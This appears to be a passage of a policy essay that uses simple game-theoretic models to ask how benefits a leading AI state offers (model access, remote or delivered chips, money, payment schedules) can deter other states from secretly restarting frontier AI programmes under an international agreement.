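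*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* are processors built into AI chips that can report or restrict what the chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which the chips' rules expire after a set period, for example three months, unless major states sign an update. If the benefit were a supply of these chips and the provider were one of the signatories, it could make the chips largely stop working within three months by refusing to sign. Each signatory could do this to everyone's chips, so a provider that wanted to cut off only one recipient would need a separate licence for each country.

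Construction time also helps the provider. A recipient with no large data centre would have to build one, which according to Finke takes 4 to 12 months at the fastest. The recipient gains little until the building is finished, so if inspectors notice the construction, L could be close to zero. A recipient that already has supervised data centres could start much sooner.

With r + μ at 0.1, all these times are well within the four-year limit. At 0.5, a provider that took three months to withdraw chips would have less than seven months left for detection and political argument. Governments may well argue for most of that time, especially if they have to rule out a false alarm first.

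### The first defector's head start

A slow response also gives the violator a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the stability of an agreement between two rival blocs depends mainly on the size of that lead. In its model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one side defects, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

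Let p be the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is less than 1 if p is below 0.74, so a side would need odds of almost three to one to prefer defecting. If the other side responds at once, p should stay near 0.5.

The result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit on p falls to 0.56, and a short head start could be enough. A greater danger of catastrophe works the other way. With winning worth 1.5, no head start would justify defecting if the chance of catastrophe was above 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/1.5, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

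The paper acknowledges that treating defeat as no better than a catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

A state may gain less by defecting from an agreement whose chips only report violations than from one whose chips refuse to carry out forbidden work, even though the first agreement looks weaker. If the chips only report, both sides can resume development immediately, so the first defector gains little. If the chips refuse, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the restrictions can resume development while its rivals cannot, and its lead could be much larger.

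For a recipient of benefits, p would usually start well below 0.5, because the provider is ahead and may still be developing AI. A head start matters less to a recipient than to an equal rival, though it would matter more if the provider had paused its own development.

### A response window that shrinks

Even if a provider's inspectors and officials work as fast as before, the time available to respond may shrink. Gan analyses this for a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of computing power keep doubling every six months.

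In the game's single round, each country either pauses or secretly advances, and inspectors may discover a secret advance in time for the other country to restart its own programme. Gan assumes surviving is worth 1 to each country and control over the outcome is worth another 4, divided equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. These assumptions give the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

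| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| It advances and the other country does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other country advances | 0.6 |

For example, if both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Once a violation is discovered, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible.

Inspectors can deter violations without catching most of them. A country that advances secretly gets a payoff of 1.0 if inspectors find out in time and 3.2 if they do not, compared with 2.5 for pausing. It risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, so a detection chance of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, is enough to deter it. But a country that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two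 countries are willing to pay for.

The chance of detecting a secret advance in time depends on the monitoring rate, m, which is the average number of findings inspectors make each month, and the response window, w, which is the number of months before the advance becomes decisive. The probability is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterring cheating requires a probability of at least 32 per cent, so m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can be met only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

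For the follower, Gan sets the window equal to the time it would need to reach the leader's frozen frontier. At first this is 12 months, twice the original lag, because about 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these ideas run out as the gap closes. The visible gap stays the same during the pause, but a secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner.

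| Month of the pause | Months to catch up | Findings a month needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If a country needed two months to restart, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, a pause would be safer and more valuable, and cooperation would last until month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin at the original monitoring cost because that window is too short.

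The shrinking window is more convincing than any of these dates, because it follows from the growth of computing power during the pause, while the dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen frontier is decisive in itself. In the underlying model of AI progress, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after it restarts, so the breakout would fail if all that mattered was reaching top-expert AI first.

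The threat to race can also lose its credibility. When Gan replaces the assumed dangers with those from the underlying model, a race at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A provider that responds to cheating by withholding benefits would not have this problem.

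The game has a single round, so neither country can punish the other later, and the prospect of losing future cooperation does not deter them. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier, while false findings could make it harder. Discounting would weaken the threat of late detection, so deterrence would require more monitoring.

The game also has no benefit payments, and adding them would not necessarily help. Suppose the leader gives the follower a benefit worth 0.3 to each of them, which stops if inspectors discover a violation in time. Only a 28 per cent chance of detection is then needed to deter the follower. But the pause is now worth less to the leader, so it will accept less monitoring, and cooperation ends around month 17 instead of month 18.9. The benefit would extend the pause only if it were worth less to the leader than to the follower, or if the follower paid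 a larger share of the inspection costs.

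## AI access, computing power and money as the benefit

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts the benefits a leading AI state could offer into three groups: resources for developing AI, such as computing power; access to finished AI systems; and a share of the money that AI earns. Two benefits with the same value b to the recipient can differ greatly in how well they deter a breakout, because a state that breaks out loses only the benefits it can't keep or replace.

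### The effective stake

Let f, the fallback, be what the recipient still gets each year after the provider stops, either because it kept something or because it found a substitute. A state that breaks out then earns a + f a year instead of a. The effective stake is

b − f − a,

and it takes the place of s in the basic condition:

δ(b − f − a)/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

Each unit of fallback raises the minimum benefit by one unit. In the invented example, with a = 3, b = 5 and g = 4, a fallback of 1 halves the recipient's stake and raises the discount-factor threshold from 0.67 to 0.8, while a fallback of 2 reduces the stake to zero.

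Adding all of f to a can overstate what a violator would have, because a country with its own frontier model has little use for somebody else's free one. Only the part of the fallback that its own programme does not duplicate should count.

The fallback can also be negative. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country that had planned on the benefits more vulnerable than before they began. This could happen if its hospitals and tax offices ran on the provider's models and would take years to switch. With f = −1, the stake in the example is 3 and the threshold falls to 0.57. Such dependence deters a breakout, but it also lets the provider threaten a cut-off over unrelated disputes. A government that foresaw this would keep backup systems running, which would raise f again.

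| Benefit | What b measures | What x measures | What it adds to g | What stays after withdrawal | How fast it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI access | Value of the work the models do | Cost of running the models, plus any risk of misuse | Model answers that help train a secret project | Finished work, saved answers, rival or free models | Almost at once |
| Remote computing | Value of the work done on rented chips | Rent that other customers would pay | Hidden training runs on the provider's machines | Results and models already trained | Almost at once, after any legal notice |
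| Delivered chips | Value of the work the chips do each year | Price of the chips | Chips moved into a frontier project | The chips, as they age | Only future deliveries stop |
| Money | The amount paid | The amount paid | Anything the project can buy | All past payments | At the next payment date |

The table has no column for the cost of restraint, a, because a depends on the recipient's own frontier programme. The choice of benefit affects a only if that programme relies on something the provider can withhold, such as chips.

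### AI access

A provider that runs the models on its own servers can block a country at any time. Companies already do this. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, according to Dennis and colleagues. Individuals can get round such blocks with a virtual private network, but a ministry or a large company would find it harder to rely on one.

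Access is a weaker benefit because the recipient can use other models. It adds to the stake only the margin between the provider's best model and the best one the recipient could use instead. Anyone can download and run an open model, and nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. Dennis and colleagues judged that the best open models were relatively close to the best closed ones, and in late 2026 they are still only months behind.

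Putting a value on a lag in months takes guesswork. Suppose the newest model would be worth 10 a year to the recipient and each month of lag reduces a model's value by 3 per cent, both invented numbers. A free model six months behind is then worth 8.3 a year, so access to the newest one adds 1.7. That is less than the 3 a year the recipient could earn from its own programme, so access alone would not persuade it to forgo the programme. The free model would have to be almost two years behind before access added 5 a year.

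If AI improved so fast that each month of lag meant a 10 per cent loss, a six-month lead would add 4.7. Rapid progress therefore makes access a stronger benefit, but it probably also raises what a country hopes to earn from its own frontier programme.

The fallback also depends on what happens to the developers of open models, several of which are Chinese. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, late November 2026) cited people familiar with Moonshot AI, one of these developers, who said it expected the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If each release was as close to the frontier as before, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Those three extra months would lengthen a six-month lag to nine, which would raise the margin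 from 1.7 to 2.4 at a loss of 3 per cent a month. By slowing Chinese developers, the United States could make access to American models a more valuable inducement for everyone else.

Some of the benefit of access also lasts after the access ends. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers from a more capable one, and it keeps the trained model after losing access. One of the newspaper's sources said that better safeguards against distillation partly explained why another Chinese company, Z.AI, was late with its next flagship model. If losing those answers can delay a large developer, they were quite valuable. A provider that offered access without such safeguards would increase both g and f.

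### Computing power by remote access

A recipient can use computing power remotely in the provider's data centres or receive the chips themselves. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed. The cloud company could also classify the jobs its customers run, to check that nobody is training a prohibited model. Both features keep g and f low.

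Restricting access to computing power by law takes longer than switching it off. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips that they know will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which announced the rule four days before it took effect (BIS, 2026), said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

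Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The legal part of the delay, L, is therefore about three months, but the government took four years to act. A treaty that fixed the response in advance could avoid most of that political delay. Without one, four years is more realistic, and at r + μ = 0.1 it would take up almost all the time the provider has in the example.

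A provider that withdraws remote computing may lose little, because it can rent the chips to someone else. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. The rule may have contributed to the fall, but a month of prices is too little evidence to tell how much.

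Moonshot's expectation is also relevant to a. If a state's frontier programme runs on rented chips, the provider can stop the benefit and slow the programme at the same time. If losing that computing power halved the programme's earnings, from 3 to 1.5, the stake would rise from 2 to 3.5 and the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.53.

The evidence for such a large effect is thin. It comes from unnamed sources describing what a company expects, and doubling the time between releases does not necessarily halve earnings. Developers also adapt. For example, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

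In *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, Opp (2008) models a firm investing in a country whose government can seize all the proceeds. Investment is possible only if the government would be a sufficiently inferior producer on its own. But a less capable government also has a weaker threat and gets a smaller share of the gains, so its payoff does not consistently rise or fall with its ability. Similarly, a recipient with no prospect of running a frontier programme would be easy to keep in an AI deal but would have little leverage to bargain for a large b.

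### Delivered chips

Chips in the recipient's own buildings keep working after the provider stops sending more. Suppose the value of a chip's work shrinks each year to a fraction ρ of what it was the year before, and the provider delivers just enough to keep the total at b. After withdrawal, the recipient still has chips worth ρb in the first year, ρ²b in the second and so on. The present value of these leftovers is δρb/(1 − δρ), so compliance pays if

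δ(b − a)/(1 − δ) − δρb/(1 − δρ) ≥ g.

With ρ = 0.7 and the usual a, b and g, the threshold is 0.85, compared with 0.67 for a benefit that stops completely. At δ = 0.9, the recipient loses 18 by breaking out and keeps leftovers worth 8.5, a net loss of 9.5. If the chips kept 85 per cent of their value each year, the leftovers would be worth 16.3 and the deal would fail. For the deal to hold at that δ, the chips must lose at least 18 per cent of their value each year. Fast progress in chip design therefore helps the provider by making old chips less useful.

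The United States attaches many conditions to the chips it allows to be exported. Under a January 2026 rule on sales of H200 chips to China, exports could not exceed half of the computing power shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule, as published in the Federal Register, also required an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it left and required buyers to screen remote users. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, buyers that rent out computing power also may not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

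Most of these checks happen before export. Once the chips have arrived, the main penalty is refusing the next shipment. Under the November rule, for example, data centres that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence "face future export restrictions". That threat does little to deter a buyer once it has all the chips it wants.

The US government came close to offering computing power as a conditional benefit in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the advanced chips that many countries could install by the end of 2027. Each country's cap was 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing speed in US export law. Governments that committed to protecting the chips in line with US security interests could have had their cap raised by up to 100 per cent, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing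 Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The offer ended in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the administration formally rescinded most of the rule and added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. A government that had changed its laws to earn the larger cap would have been left without that benefit after four months. Recipients who remember this would estimate μ, the yearly risk of such an ending, to be well above zero.

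Knowledge is the extreme case of a benefit that a state keeps after a deal ends, because the state would lose only future discoveries, not those it has already learned. *The IAEA Solution* suggests specifying what the leader has to hand over as either all its research up to a certain date or named milestones on a schedule. The draft does not estimate the value of these deliveries, which a provider would have to do before comparing them with chips or cash.

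### Money

Money is the easiest benefit to measure, since b and x are both the amount paid. Dennis and colleagues add that recipients may prefer it to goods of the same value because they can spend it on anything. A recipient could spend it on a secret frontier project, so how much a payment adds to g depends on whether chip sellers would supply that project.

The stake is entirely future payments, which governments have a poor record of making. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. Cash deals can also break down if the recipient falls so far behind in AI that the provider no longer needs its restraint.

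### When to pay

Let b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on be the payments due in the years after this one. This year's payment has already arrived, so the recipient complies if

δ(b₁ − a) + δ²(b₂ − a) + δ³(b₃ − a) + … ≥ g.

This condition excludes past payments and must hold every year. The table compares four schedules, each worth 50 to the recipient at the start, with δ = 0.9 and a = 3. The recipient is deterred from breaking out only if it would lose at least 4 by doing so.

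| Schedule | Cost of breaking out in year 1 | Cost of breaking out in year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 at the start | −27 | −27 |
| 25 at the start and 2.5 every year | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| 5 every year | 18 | 18 |
| 3.5 for five years, then about 6 every year | 19.5 | 27.4 |

A negative cost means the recipient would gain by returning to development even without the one-shot gain. A lump sum paid at the start therefore does not deter the recipient from returning to development later. Paying half at the start also fails, because the remaining 2.5 a year is less than the recipient could earn on its own. In this example the provider can pay at most about 15.6 in advance, or 31 per cent of the package, which reduces the yearly payment to 3.4, the minimum benefit at δ = 0.9.

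Rising payments are the strongest deterrent for a given total value. Thomas and Worrall (1994) found the same pattern in a model of foreign investment, where the host government can seize what a company has built, such as a mine, and no court protects the company. The company invests little at first and more later, while its expected future returns decline and the host's share grows. By the time the investment is large, the host would lose a large income by seizing it.

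Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026) find evidence of such delays in data on oil and gas fields worldwide. In the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France sharply reduced their use of military power to protect their companies' contracts abroad. Companies from those countries then delayed production by two to four years, as other multinationals already did. The delay cost each host country about $1 billion a year in revenue, but host governments received a larger share of the income. This is good evidence that parties postpone gains when outside enforcement weakens, although an AI provider would be postponing benefits rather than production.

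In Ray's more general model, the most generous terms also come late, and the party that can commit to its current terms takes a disproportionate share of the gains at first. In one of Ray's examples, a lender increases its loans each year until they level off. A provider of computing power could similarly start with a small allocation and increase it as the recipient complies.

Delay is not always necessary. In Ray's model, it disappears if the party that might renege has all the bargaining power from the start, and the results concern parties who are not too patient. In the table above, equal payments of 5 are already more than enough, but delay is more useful when the recipient is close to its threshold. Payments also cannot rise without limit. Where the parties can transfer money freely, Ray's committed party eventually earns nothing from the agreement, but a provider in an AI deal would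 leave if it earned nothing. At δ = 0.9, it would stop once a year's benefits cost more than 7.2, and if both sides could foresee that, the deal would unravel from the start.

A deposit, like the bond that Shapiro and Stiglitz considered, gives the recipient something else to lose. Suppose the recipient places D with a neutral bank, earns interest at its own discount rate, and forfeits the deposit and that year's interest after a confirmed breakout. The condition becomes

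δ(b − a)/(1 − δ) + D ≥ g.

At δ = 0.8 and b = 3.5, the loss of future benefits is worth only 2, and a deposit of 2 makes up the difference. If the bank paid less interest, the deposit would have to be larger, and b would have to cover the cost of posting it.

The provider could instead fund the deposit by paying the whole 50 into an account that releases 5 a year to the recipient and returns the balance to the provider after a breakout. For the recipient, this works like equal instalments. The provider is no longer tempted to stop paying, because it has already paid in full, but it could still try to recover the balance by alleging a violation.

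The account could hold shares instead of cash. Dennis and colleagues describe a proposal for a public fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. The fund would be worth more if AI became more profitable, which is also when a frontier programme would become more tempting. If *a* rose from 3 to 4, a fixed benefit of 4 would no longer deter anyone, whereas dividends might have risen too. But dividends need not rise with *a*, because a young company can become very valuable without paying any.

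### Benefits that cost less than they are worth

The provider keeps supplying a benefit only if its yearly cost, x, is at most δh. If each unit of value to the recipient costs the provider c, then x = cb and the highest sustainable benefit is

b ≤ δh/c.

For cash, c is 1. If access costs the provider half of what it is worth to the recipient, c is 0.5 and the highest sustainable benefit doubles, from 7.2 to 14.4 at δ = 0.9 and from 4 to 8 at δ = 0.5. Deterring a breakout at δ = 0.5 requires a benefit of 7, so access makes a deal possible where cash could not. The lowest workable δ falls from about 0.65 to 0.47, provided that access leaves no fallback.

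Access could plausibly cost this little to provide. The company has already paid to develop the model, so serving another country takes only chips and electricity. But if chips are scarce, serving the recipient means turning away paying customers, and the cost is close to the market price. The provider also has to count the harm that access might do. If each unit costs 0.5 to serve and carries an expected harm of 0.3 from misuse or distillation, the limit at δ = 0.9 falls from 14.4 to 9.

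Some benefits cost the provider more than they are worth to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues stress that computing power is of limited use without skilled staff, data and reliable infrastructure. If a country could use only 60 per cent of the computing power it received, a provider willing to spend 7.2 could give it a benefit worth only 4.3. Cash, or a package that included training and power stations, would be better for such a country.

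### Which terms can be estimated

Market prices give a fair estimate of b and x for remote computing. At the late November 2026 price of $7.19 an hour, renting one B300 chip for a year costs about $63,000, and renting 10,000 costs about $630 million. A country that already rents chips at that price values them at least that highly. For a country that does not, the price probably overestimates b, but it still shows what the provider gives up.

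The benefits offered so far have been much smaller. A US partnership to expand AI access in developing countries pledged $100 million, which would rent fewer than 1,600 such chips for a year.

A provider can roughly estimate the total value of AI access to a country from what its companies and agencies already spend on models. That spending is little help in estimating how much more those models are worth than the next best one. Tests can measure how far one model is behind another, but not how much a government would suffer from using the older one. The only direct evidence would come from watching what users do when they lose access.

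The delay before withdrawal consists of the legal notice period, which is easy to look up, and a political delay that nobody can predict well. A provider can use resale and rental prices to estimate how fast chips lose value, although a shortage can keep old chips expensive for years.

How much a country loses by restraint is mostly a guess. Its spending on its frontier programme gives some idea of what its government expects to gain, but governments also spend on prestige and can misjudge the returns. The one-shot gain is even harder to estimate, because it depends on a secret project that does not yet exist and on how much that project could use the benefits themselves. The value of h is a political judgement about danger, which a provider may prefer not to disclose.

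The minimum benefit depends on a and g, so a provider that knows exactly how much it is paying may still not know whether that is enough.

### One country and three kinds of benefit

In an example with invented numbers, a frontier programme would earn a country 3 a year. The country and the provider both have a discount factor of 0.9. The provider values the country's restraint at 8 a year and can spend 4 a year on AI access, computing power or money.

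- Access costs the provider half of what it is worth, so b is 8. Free models would give the country 3 of that anyway. Distillation raises g from 4 to 5.
- Remote computing is worth what it costs, 4. The provider can watch how the country uses it, so g is only 3. The country's programme also needs rented chips, so after withdrawal it would earn 2 a year.
- Delivered chips are worth 4 as well, and they keep 70 per cent of their value each year. The country could move them into a secret project, which raises g to 6.
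- Money is worth 4. It buys some of what a secret project needs, so g is 5.

| Benefit | Cost of breaking out | One-shot gain | Lowest δ at which compliance pays | Does the country comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI access | 18 | 5 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Remote computing | 18 | 3 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Delivered chips | 2.2 | 6 | 0.93 | No |
| Money | 9 | 5 | 0.83 | Yes |

The success of each benefit depends on a different guess. Access stops deterring the country if free models improve enough to raise the fallback from 3 to about 4.5. Remote computing fails if another supplier replaces half of it, since the country would then keep 2 a year and its programme would earn 3 again. Money involves no uncertainty about b, but it leaves the least room for error about a. The payment is too small if the programme would earn 3.5 a year instead of 3.

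The provider could make delivered chips a sufficient benefit by spending about 4.5 a year, if the extra chips did not add to g. It could also send chips that need a new licence every three months, like the flexible hardware-enabled designs. If these chips stopped working after a breakout, the country would be left with nothing useful from them. It would then lose 9 by breaking out instead of 2.2, enough to outweigh a one-shot gain of 6, as long as it had not learned to bypass the licence.
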